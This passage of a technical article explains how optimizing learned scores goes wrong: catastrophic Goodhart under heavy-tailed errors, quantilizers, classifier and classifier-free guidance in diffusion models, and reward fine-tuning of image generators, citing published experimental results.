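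When scores are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(βr(x)) is infinite for every β above 0, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite and the tilted distribution doesn't exist. For any target average score, however high, some distribution then provably reaches it with almost no KL divergence from the original.

This construction works with the 1/x³ errors. Increasing the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, with everything else kept in proportion, raises the average error by about 15. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. Increasing the chance of an error above a million from 10^−18 to 1 in 100,000 in the same way also raises the average by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Shifting a standard bell curve by 15 would give a KL divergence of 112 nats.

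Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because nearly all the samples are still ordinary and average true quality stays about the same. The theorem also shows only that such distributions exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely produce a different one.

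Quantilizers have a similar problem. Suppose V follows N(0,1) and is independent of the error. The table gives the average true quality of what a quantilizer picks.

| Fraction q | Bell-curve errors, N(0,1) | Heavy-tailed errors, 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When the errors follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the score is a gain in V. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from one huge error and an ordinary V, so being more selective makes the result worse. Taylor's bound on harm still holds in that case, but the quantilizer produces almost no gain in V.

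Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They also checked two reward models for language. Starling's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly like a bell curve, as did a smaller model's scores for random text, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Samples of this size can't reveal a flaw with a probability of 10^−12, so they also ran the automated search. Errors from a single flaw with a finite score are technically light-tailed, but in the example above such a flaw came to dominate the tilted distribution at β ≈ 1.43.

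Independence is the less realistic assumption. Suppose that mediocre pictures are hard to judge and all others are easy: the error follows N(0,4) when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every level of quality and is light-tailed. But the highest scores now come almost entirely from mediocre pictures with large errors. As the threshold rises, the average V of the pictures above it approaches 1 and grows no further. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but pictures with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass and therefore dominate.)

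Errors can also depend on quality because the two compete for resources. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximizing a score that leaves out some things people care about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by their standards.

Capping the score prevents the heavy-tail problem. If r(x) always lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can't make any input more than exp(β) times as likely. However, a cap can discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the system would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

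### Is sampling a kind of maximizing?

The derivation of the tilted distribution was part of another LessWrong discussion, in which a commenter complained that many people treat sampling from a conditional generative model as practically the same as searching for the input with the highest score. In machine learning, the two procedures use different code and produce different kinds of output.

Another commenter replied that sampling from a conditional distribution is "basically equivalent" to maximizing with a penalty for departing from the prior, here the generative model's original distribution. The commenter's argument was the derivation above with β = 1. The commenter noted one difference, which is that conditioning on an event removes some outcomes completely, while a tilt only makes them rarer. Giving the unwanted outcomes a score of minus infinity removes this difference.

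The reply gave a counterexample in which someone wants GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. They could sample five essays and keep the one a sentiment classifier rates most positive, or they could search all possible essays for the best combination of sentiment and log probability. The five samples should include a reasonable essay, but the search would probably find something like "good good good" repeated for 600 tokens.

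Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose each token of a natural essay has a probability of about 1/8, so the log probability of any one natural essay is about −1,250. Suppose also that the first ten tokens of the repetitive essay have log probabilities of −5 each, and that the model then gives each further "good" a probability of 90%. The repetitive essay's log probability is about −112, more than 1,100 nats higher than that of any natural essay. The classifier probably scores it highly too, but a random draw would produce it only about once in 10^49 attempts.

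The mathematical step that fails is easy to find if the objective is written out differently:

average over x from q of [ r(x) + (1/β) log p(x) ] + (1/β) H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher the more evenly q spreads over many outputs. Choosing a single essay adds no entropy, so only the bracketed term is left to maximize. The essay that maximizes it is the mode of the tilted distribution, which can be nothing like a typical sample. The commenters ended up close to this view. Conditioning solves a maximization over distributions, but a conditional sample doesn't solve any such maximization over single outputs.

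Conditional samples aren't always safe, though. One participant pointed out that the interesting cases are those where the condition is extremely improbable, and the example with the degenerate input supports this. Among random pictures with a score above 5, the degenerate input turns up less than once in a billion draws. But ordinary faces score above 20 with a probability of about 10^−72, so a random picture with a score above 20 is practically certain to be the degenerate input.

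## Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Best-of-n only chooses among finished pictures, whereas guidance changes the sampling itself. It adds a push towards the requested category at every denoising step of a diffusion model, so a single run can produce a high-scoring picture without generating and discarding hundreds of others.

### A push derived from Bayes' rule

Suppose a diffusion model has learned p(x), the density of pictures of every kind, and a user wants only pictures with the label y. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes p(y), which is the same for every picture:

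∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

The diffusion model already estimates ∇log p(x), the density gradient. The other term is the gradient of a classifier's log probability, the same kind of gradient that activation maximization climbs. Classifier guidance multiplies it by a strength w:

∇log p(x) + w ∇log p(y|x)

With w = 0 the sampler ignores the label, and with w = 1 it samples from p(x|y). Above 1, the expression is the gradient of log [ p(x) p(y|x)^w ], the tilted distribution with log p(y|x) as the score and β = w. (Some papers call plain conditional sampling w = 0, so their values are lower by 1.)

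Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, explain how classifier guidance fits into a single step of the noisy sampler. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Over such a short distance, log p(y|x) is approximately linear, with slope g. Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(w g·x) moves its mean to μ + wΣg and leaves its covariance unchanged, just as tilting moved the one-dimensional faces from N(2,1) to N(2 + β, 1). The guided sampler therefore still draws at random at every step, but from a Gaussian with a slightly shifted mean.

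The classifier has to work on half-finished pictures, which are mostly noise at the start. An ordinary classifier was not trained on such pictures, and following its gradient from static can produce a fooling image. It would also be far too confident. In the one-dimensional example, let the noisy value be αx_0 + σε with α² + σ² = 1. Noisy faces then follow N(2α,1), noisy non-faces follow N(−2α,1), and the correct face score is 4αx instead of 4x. At α = 0.1, a noisy value of 2 has only a 69% probability of being a face, but a classifier for clean inputs would give 99.97%.

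Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifiers on pictures with the same distribution of noise levels as the diffusion model's training pictures, and gave the classifiers each picture's noise level as an input.

### Diversity exchanged for fidelity

Dhariwal and Nichol wanted diffusion models to catch up with GANs, whose users could already trade some variety for better-looking images. They tested guidance on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with two diffusion models, one trained without labels and one that received the label as an input. The second model samples from p(x|y) even without guidance, which corresponds to w = 1, so adding classifier guidance raises the effective weight above 1.

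Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. Higher is better for every column except FID.

| Diffusion model | Total strength w | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 0 | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
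| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | 1 | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 2 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 11 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In a diffusion model conditioned on class labels, raising the guidance weight w from 1 to 11 increased precision from 0.69 to 0.88 and halved recall. FID, which is sensitive to both fidelity and variety, was best at an intermediate weight. At 128 × 128 pixels, milder guidance let a diffusion model overtake the GAN BigGAN-deep while still covering more of the data, with an FID of 2.97 against 6.02 and a recall of 0.59 against 0.35.

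The two rows with w = 1 have FIDs of 33.0 and 10.9, although they should be the same because both describe p(x|y) by Bayes' rule. At w = 1 without labels, the classifier gave the requested category a probability of about 50% for the finished pictures, but Dhariwal and Nichol couldn't see that category in them. At least with that model, strong guidance seems to have partly made up for a poor classifier gradient.

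They also wrote that they could increase the classifier's weight tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". The pictures do look like the requested category at that strength. But Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that attacks on classifiers also follow the classifier's gradient, and that FID and the Inception Score are both computed using a classifier network. The scores could have improved partly because the pictures were better at fooling such networks.

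### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by using Bayes' rule again, this time in the other direction:

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x)

Both terms on the right are density gradients, so a diffusion model can estimate them. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives classifier-free guidance:

∇log p(x) + w [ ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x) ]

Classifier-free guidance uses one network to denoise both with and without a label. Ho and Salimans trained it by replacing the label with a blank for a random 10% or 20% of the pictures. (Using a blank half the time gave worse results.) To generate a picture, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, once with the label and once with the blank, and extrapolates from the unlabelled prediction past the labelled one. In a text-to-image model, the prompt takes the place of the label.

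On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, FID improved from 7.27 without extra guidance to 2.43 at w = 1.3, then worsened to 7.86 at w = 2 and 21.53 at w = 5. The Inception Score rose throughout, from 82 to 421. The FID of 2.43 is better than Dhariwal and Nichol's result with a classifier, which is decent evidence that guidance can improve these scores without attacking a classifier. Ho and Salimans add that the difference between two network outputs is generally not the gradient of any function, so it can't be the gradient of a hidden classifier.

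Classifier-free guidance does, however, approximate the gradient of the diffusion classifier described earlier. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) attributes the better pictures to p(x|y), which has to account for the whole picture, unlike an ordinary classifier.

Very strong guidance produces saturated colours, which Ho and Salimans noticed at w = 4. This happens because guidance can push pixel values out of range. Suppose that for some pixel the network predicts a brightness of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. At w = 7.5, a common default for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the guided prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is above the maximum. Chitwan Saharia and colleagues at Google ran into this problem in 2022 while building Imagen, and rescaled the out-of-range predictions at each step. Rescaling keeps the colours in range but doesn't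 restore the variety lost to strong guidance.

In theory, people should use plain conditional samples. They use strong guidance anyway because text-to-image models without it tend to produce incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt, as *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* notes.

### Guided pictures do not follow the tilted distribution

Guided sampling does not draw from p(x) p(y|x)^w, even with perfect networks and infinitely small steps, although many papers have said that it does.

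A correct sampler for the tilted distribution would need the density gradient of that distribution after noise is added to it. Guidance instead adds noise first, then tilts the noisy density p_t(x) by the noisy classifier p_t(y|x). The two orders give the same result only when no noise is left.

In the one-dimensional example with w = 10, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the distribution of ordinary faces. Its median is about 2.1 instead of 2, because the classifier already gives almost every face a probability near 100%, and raising a number near 1 to the tenth power changes it little. But the guided sampler without fresh noise has a median of about 4.6, so its typical face is more extreme than 99% of ordinary ones. Its faces also vary about half as much, with the middle two thirds lying between about 4.1 and 5.1, compared with 1 and 3 for ordinary faces.

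The extra distance comes from the early steps. The gradient of the noisy classifier's log probability is 4α times the probability of "not face". Near the start, that probability is around 50% for nearly every input because noise hides the difference between the classes. This uncertainty would have gone away as the noise fell even without guidance, but guidance multiplies the gradient it produces. By the time the classifier's probability of "face" is close to 100% and the gradient is close to zero, the sample has already moved too far.

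*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes that occupy separate intervals. Every possible sample then belongs to one class with certainty, so p(y|x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore the same for every positive w. Yet the paper proves that as w grows, the guided samples crowd towards the edge of their interval farthest from the other class. These samples don't have a higher score than the others, because the classifier scores every point in the interval equally. For two overlapping Gaussians, the paper finds that the samples move outwards roughly in proportion to the square root of w.

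Their third result concerns imperfect networks. Strong guidance first carries a sample past the edge of the data, into a region that the model rarely saw in training, and then back. If the network is wrong in that region, the sample may never return. For any average error above zero, however small, there are cases in which a large enough w almost always produces a sample outside the data. This is probably part of why generated images degrade at high guidance strengths in practice, although the proof uses specially constructed errors. They suggest using the largest w at which samples don't move past the edge of the data and back.

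The result even depends on which sampler one uses. Without guidance, the noisy sampler and the noise-free one give the same distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* works through a case in which all pictures follow N(0,2) and those with the right label follow N(0,1). The variances are

- 2 / (w + 1) for the tilted distribution,
- (2 − 2^(2−2w)) / (2w − 1) for the noisy guided sampler, and
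- 2^(1−w) for the noise-free guided sampler.

At w = 5 these are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.06. Both samplers lose more variety than the tilt does, and the noise-free sampler loses far more.

The same paper, by Bradley and Nakkiran, gives an exact description of the noisy guided sampler. In the limit of small steps, each step combines an ordinary noise-free step for p(x|y) with a small random move towards a distribution formed by tilting the noisy densities with strength 2w − 1. The sampler makes only one such move before the noise level changes, so it never settles into any of these distributions. When Bradley and Nakkiran made several moves per noise level with Stable Diffusion XL, the pictures generally improved, and sometimes looked good at w = 1. This suggests that people use guidance partly to repair mistakes made during sampling.

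### Why guidance makes pictures look better

If guidance distorts the distribution, its effect on quality needs another explanation. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) attribute this effect to a difference between the two predictions that is unrelated to labels.

Training pushes a diffusion model to cover all its training pictures, so the model spreads its density too widely and some samples land outside the real data. Denoising without a label is harder, and the density learned without labels is spread even more widely. One model had an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. The ratio p(x|y)/p(x) therefore falls as a picture moves away from real data in any direction, and pushing samples to raise the ratio brings stray ones back.

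This suggested that the blank label wasn't needed. In *autoguidance*, the method that Karras and colleagues propose, the weak prediction comes from a smaller and less-trained version of the same model, which gets the same label as the main one. Where the two agree, nothing happens. Where they disagree, the sampler moves away from the weaker model's answer. Their results for a small model on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, each at its best strength, were:

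| Method | w | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 2.56 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 1.4 | 2.23 |
| Classifier-free guidance at some noise levels only | 2.1 | 1.68 |
| Autoguidance | 2.1 | 1.34 |

The third row comes from a method that Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published the same year. It switches guidance off when the noise is very high or very low. Its success fits the one-dimensional example, in which most of the overshoot came from the noisy early steps.

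Autoguidance also works without labels, lowering the FID from 11.67 to 3.86. Without a label there is no category to push towards, so the improvement can only come from correcting the model's errors. Raising w in ordinary guidance turned images of an unusual palace into a more idealized one, while autoguidance kept a wider range of compositions.

The weak model has to make the same kind of mistakes as the strong one. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging a good model. They randomly switched off 5% of the strong model's units and 10% of the weak model's, which gave FIDs of 4.98 and 15.00 on their own. Guiding the strong model with the weak one brought the FID down to 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. When one model had missing units and the other had extra noise in its input, guidance didn't help.

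The main obstacle is that developers of large image generators rarely publish an early, smaller version. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes to avoid training another model by getting the weak prediction from the main network, with some of its units randomly switched off during a second run. But Karras and colleagues had found that artificially damaged copies of an ordinary model made useless guides, so it isn't clear that switching off units would produce the right kind of errors.

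In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2026) guided the same one-dimensional diffusion model with two different classifiers, starting from the same noise, and got very different paths. In both cases the samples moved away from the classifier's decision boundary, where the classes are hard to tell apart. They argue that most bad pictures lie near that boundary, so avoiding it improves quality.

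For real pictures, their evidence is indirect. They trained a second model to move generated pictures towards similar real ones, expecting it to help mainly near the boundary. On CIFAR-10 at w = 2.25, this improved the FID from 8.0 to 5.8. However, moving generated pictures closer to real ones should improve the FID whether or not the bad pictures are near the boundary. The same diffusion model had an FID of 1.85 without extra guidance, so the correction reversed only part of the increase caused by guidance. The method gave unsatisfactory results on ImageNet, where different ways of measuring similarity picked very different "nearest" photographs.

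The explanation from Karras and colleagues is better supported, because autoguidance improves quality without pushing away from any other class. Their explanation doesn't cover why guided pictures match their prompts more closely, which presumably comes from the label.

### A pull towards one picture

The newest analysis is from November 2026. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, build the quality gap into their assumptions. They describe the pictures for one prompt as several Gaussian clusters with centres μ_k, all equally far from a common centre m. For the model without a prompt, they use a single Gaussian around m. The noise-free guided sampler then gives exactly

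p_w(x|y) = W(x) × Σ π_k N( x; m + w(μ_k − m), wΣ )

where π_k is the share of cluster k and Σ is the covariance of the clusters. The sum describes exaggeration, since whatever sets a cluster apart from the average picture becomes w times as large. The factor W(x) is largest at a single picture, the one that the sampler would make from a starting noise of exactly zero, and it shrinks for pictures that come from starting points farther out. So guidance exaggerates each kind of picture and also favours those close to one prototype.

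The face at the zero latent was not the most probable face, but stronger guidance does favor the kind of picture that zero noise produces. An experiment with FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, tested this using prompts whose pictures split about evenly into two kinds at w = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. A vision-language model sorted 512 pictures at each guidance strength, and these were compared with a prototype, the picture made from "zero" noise. Real zeros gave badly flawed pictures, so only the coarse structure of the noise was removed. As w rose towards 12, more and more pictures were of the same kind as the prototype, but the other kind never disappeared. The formula also predicts that both kinds remain, because W(x) doesn't narrow to a point however large w becomes.

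The one-dimensional example shows both this effect and the one Chidambaram and colleagues found, in which samples move to the edge of their class, though the two may look like opposites. A sample that starts at exactly zero ends at 4.6, far out on the side away from the non-faces, and the other samples crowd around it.

Pfrommer and colleagues still describe guidance as critical to the success of diffusion models. Developers of the leading commercial image generators of 2026 seldom publish how they set it, and these generators may not apply it as a separate step. In 2022 Chenlin Meng and colleagues showed that a network can learn to imitate the guided prediction in a single run, and in 2024 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [dev], a model trained in this way. Plain samples from such a model are already guided, so they have the reduced variety that guidance causes.

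### What keeps a guided picture realistic

In the earlier two-number example, only x distinguishes faces from non-faces, so the classifier term doesn't affect the other number, v. Activation maximization therefore left v at 50. Under guidance, the density gradient acts on v at every step, and the sampler starts from noise with the right spread, so v ends up following N(0,1) at any guidance strength and only x is exaggerated.

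In a photograph, v stands for everything that pictures of all categories share, such as smooth surfaces, consistent lighting and sharp edges. The diffusion model supplies these features, so a classifier that hasn't learned them does no harm as long as its gradient has no random components in those directions. Real classifiers' gradients do have such components, which is how adversarial examples arise. Training the classifier on noisy pictures weakens these components, and the diffusion model removes part of what they add at the next step. If w is large enough, their effect still outweighs the diffusion model's correction.

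Guidance at the usual strengths is therefore closer to sampling than to maximizing. It starts from random noise, keeps the density gradient at full weight, and never searches for the picture with the highest classifier score. But its samples are more extreme than those from the tilted distribution with the same w, so the formula for that distribution understates the effect of guidance.

Disco Diffusion, a free program that became popular in early 2022, shows the effect of weighting the classifier more heavily. It combined CLIP with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels or captions. Because CLIP had not been trained on noisy images, at each step the program estimated the clean image beneath the noise, took many random crops of it, and followed the gradient of their similarity to the prompt. It often produced striking fantasy landscapes, but it tended to render people badly,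 with misplaced features or several faces instead of one.

The diffusion model was not conditioned on the prompt, so CLIP had to supply the entire subject, and the user had to give it a large weight. CLIP also scored each piece of the picture separately, which rewarded repeating the subject all over it. ImageNet has only a handful of categories for people, so the density gradient was a poor guide to human anatomy. Later text-to-image models learned p(x|y) directly from captioned pictures. Sampling from these models produces most of the subject, and guidance only has to strengthen it.

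In the dispute over Soares's remark, one participant argued that bizarre faces from a diffusion model merely show that someone set the guidance too high. This is largely right for image generators, and the mistake does little harm because the user sees the distorted face right away and lowers the guidance.

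## Fine-tuning image generators on an aesthetic reward

Guidance steers each image toward a higher score during generation. Fine-tuning instead changes the generator's weights so that its ordinary random samples score higher. Since 2023, researchers have fine-tuned generators this way using scores meant to measure beauty or human preference. Their experiments show how continued training to raise a fixed, learned score changes a sampler.

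### Scores that stand in for human taste

The most common score in this research is the aesthetic predictor that LAION, a non-profit publisher of image datasets, released in 2022. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a linear model on top of CLIP, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. From CLIP's vector v(x) for a picture x, the predictor computes

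r(x) = w · v(x) + b

where w and b are fixed numbers learned from the ratings. The usual code first rescales v(x) to length 1, so the score is highest when v(x) points in the same direction as w. Raising it is therefore much like raising CLIP's similarity to one fixed caption, a task that noise and scattered dots can also solve. The predictor doesn't see the prompt. Most of the pictures that people rated highest were artworks, which matters later.

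Preference models learn instead from people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt. Training typically assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being chosen. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, describe two such models, PickScore and HPSv2, both built by fine-tuning a large OpenCLIP model. The choices behind PickScore came from users of a web app, and those behind HPSv2 from annotators who compared the output of many generators. A third model, ImageReward, builds on BLIP, another network that links pictures and text.

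People often disagree about such pairs. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for the HPSv2 data. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often several scores picked the users' favourite in pairs from the PickScore web app. PickScore did so 74.8% of the time, HPSv2 67.0%, ImageReward 64.6% and plain CLIP 64.3%. PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same app. The aesthetic predictor got 50.9%, which is about chance, although most of the experiments below use it as the score to raise.

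### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision, and the score of the finished picture as the payoff for the whole series. One round of their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), works as follows:

1. Generate 256 pictures in 50 steps each, and store all the half-finished versions.
2. Score the finished pictures. For each one, subtract the average score for its prompt and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a number a.
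3. Adjust the weights θ so that every step on the way to a picture becomes more likely if a is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The weights move in the direction of the average, over all the pictures, of

a × Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt), summed over the steps t

Each sampling step adds fresh noise, which moves the result slightly away from the mean that the network predicts. For images that scored well, the update shifts the predicted mean in the direction the noise moved them. After many rounds, the sampler regularly produces the kind of high-scoring images it used to produce only by chance.

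DDPO doesn't need the gradient of the score, so it also works with scores such as file size, but it needs many pictures. For the prompt "wolf", training on 20,000 scored pictures raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63. Guiding the original model with the aesthetic predictor reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model.

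DPOK, which Ying Fan and colleagues published in the same month, makes similar updates but adds a penalty for KL divergence from the original generator. A later variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each picture's reward with those of its group. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) studies GRPO alongside DDPO. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied GRPO to flow-matching models in 2025. The update requires random sampling steps, but these models normally sample without fresh noise, so both methods add some.

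### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a person's opinion can't be differentiated, but a neural network that predicts it can. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, uses the network's gradient directly to fine-tune the generator. If the sampler adds no noise along the way, the finished picture depends only on the weights, the prompt and the starting noise. The chain rule then gives the effect of every weight on the score, working backwards from the score to the pixels and then through the denoising steps. Activation maximization uses only the first part of this calculation, the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels instead of the generator.

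LoRA fine-tunes a layer with weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W unchanged. The added matrices need little memory, and users can later scale their effect up or down.

Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps worked worse than backpropagating through only the last one, because the gradients grew enormously along the way. With HPSv2 as the reward, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.270, training through all the steps reached 0.303, and training through only the last step reached 0.347. Last-step training still changes the whole sampling process, because the same added weights are active at every step. They had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed much. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

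Both kinds of training leave the procedure for generating an image unchanged but shift the distribution of the samples. The shift extends beyond the training prompts. A model that Clark and colleagues trained on the names of 45 animals also produced images of other subjects in its new style.

### The best average is a single picture

DDPO and DRaFT both train the generator to raise the average score of its pictures, and that objective does not reward variety. With unlimited training, the generator would therefore produce only the highest-scoring pictures, as would a GAN's generator trained against a frozen discriminator.

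The one-dimensional example shows that variety also falls along the way. Faces again follow N(2,1), but let the aesthetic score now be −(x − 5)², which is highest at 5. A generator with mean μ and standard deviation s then has an average score of

−(μ − 5)² − s²

If training follows the gradient of this average with respect to μ and s, the distance from μ to 5 and the spread s shrink by the same factor. When the mean has moved from 2 to 4, the spread has fallen from 1 to 0.33, and at a mean of 4.7 it is 0.1.

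### What happens as the score climbs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts. They used ImageReward, which played no part in the training, to check the quality of the pictures and how well they matched their prompts. They measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between pictures, which reflects how different the pictures look.

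| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DAV, described below, is the team's own method. The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last version of each model saved before the team judged it over-optimized, so results from longer training would look worse.

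A second preference model can also show how much of a gain is real. Clark and colleagues raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354 by training on HPSv2. Training on PickScore, which is supposed to measure much the same thing, raised the HPSv2 score only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. Much of the larger gain is therefore probably specific to HPSv2, which encouraged colourful and less photorealistic pictures.

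The most direct evidence comes from human ratings. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev] on a version of HPSv2, and trained annotators rated pictures for 500 prompts. Fine-tuning with DanceGRPO raised the reward score from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of pictures rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. With ReFL, a method similar to DRaFT, the score rose to 0.298 and the share fell to 3.1%.

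Moderate fine-tuning can still be useful. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the original Stable Diffusion produced images that matched the prompt less than half the time, while a model that Clark and colleagues trained on a mixture of three scores almost always did.

### The end states

Image generators fine-tuned on an aesthetic score shift from photographs to paintings and drawings, and then their outputs become very similar. Clark and colleagues saw their models collapse to nearly identical high-scoring images. They tried to prevent this by randomly switching off units in the aesthetic predictor, but the images converged even with 95% of the units off. Shen and colleagues found that images from models trained with DanceGRPO were too glossy and had bright edges. They also report that HPSv2 is biased towards reddish images, PickScore towards purple ones and ImageReward towards overexposed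 ones.

Maximizing other scores produces different results. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, the generator eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. A generator trained with DRaFT on a similar score drew an octopus with more than eight arms on the way to that result. In another experiment by Black and colleagues, a vision-language model described each picture, and the score measured how well the description matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

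### Why gloss instead of noise

Fine-tuning an image generator on the CLIP-based aesthetic score usually produces glossy pictures, whereas plain gradient ascent on CLIP produces noise. This is true even of DRaFT, which uses the same kind of gradient.

The starting model accounts for much of the difference. DDPO can only reinforce images the generator produces, so if the generator has made no static in 50,000 draws, DDPO has had no static to reinforce. But some of the generator's pictures look a little more like paintings than others, and the predictor scores those higher. The easiest way to raise the score is therefore to shift toward styles the model can already produce.

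DRaFT doesn't depend on lucky samples, so something else must keep it from fooling CLIP with pixel noise. One likely reason is that it trains a single set of weights for all prompts and all starting noise. A pattern that fools CLIP in one picture is of little use unless it also works in the others, whereas a style works in almost all of them. The structure of Stable Diffusion is probably another reason. The model generates a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder expands to 786,432 pixel values. The decoder's weights stay fixed in these experiments, so the model can't produce most patterns of pixel noise.

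One of DRaFT's other experiments supports this. Clark and colleagues trained the generator to draw a mouse that an ordinary ResNet-50 would classify as a cat. The fine-tuned generator drew mouse-shaped animals with cat-like textures instead of making invisible changes to the pixels.

The starting model cannot always prevent the generator from producing noise, however. When the score was file size, each bit of added grain raised it slightly, so the generator moved gradually from photographs to static. The aesthetic score is apparently easier to raise with gloss than with noise, but glossy pictures can also stop showing what the prompt asked for. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a rival method whose aesthetic score reached 7.80 while its ImageReward fell to −1.69.

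### KL penalties, early stopping and weaker add-ons

A KL penalty changes where training ends, because the best distribution under the penalty is the tilted distribution described earlier, not a single picture. In the one-dimensional example with β = 1, that distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and further training doesn't change it. Stopping the unpenalized run when its mean reaches 4 gives a standard deviation of only 0.33.

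Results from real generators are less clear. Black and colleagues left out the KL penalty and picked by eye the last version before the pictures deteriorated. They cite work on language models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which suggests that the penalty may in practice achieve no more than stopping training early. In contrast, Jie Liu and colleagues reported in the Flow-GRPO paper that, with a suitable penalty, longer training reached similar scores without the loss of quality.

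Clark and colleagues compared three remedies by training on HPSv2 and evaluating the results with PickScore. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the comparison was a weak test of KL penalties in general.

A KL penalty also has to be strong enough. The rival method with an ImageReward of −1.69 used one, as did another method in the same comparison, which had an aesthetic score of 6.63 and an ImageReward of −1.35. A weak penalty corresponds to a large β, which tilts the distribution strongly, and a strongly tilted distribution can itself consist mostly of bad pictures.

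### Searching before training, and the soft Q-function

DAV, a method by Lee and colleagues, alternates between searching and training. In the search phase, it generates several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner picture at each denoising step. It estimates the final score each would lead to and picks one at random, favouring those with higher estimates. In the training phase, the generator learns to imitate the resulting pictures, much as it originally learned from photographs. This lowers KL(search results‖model), which pushes the model to cover everything the search found.

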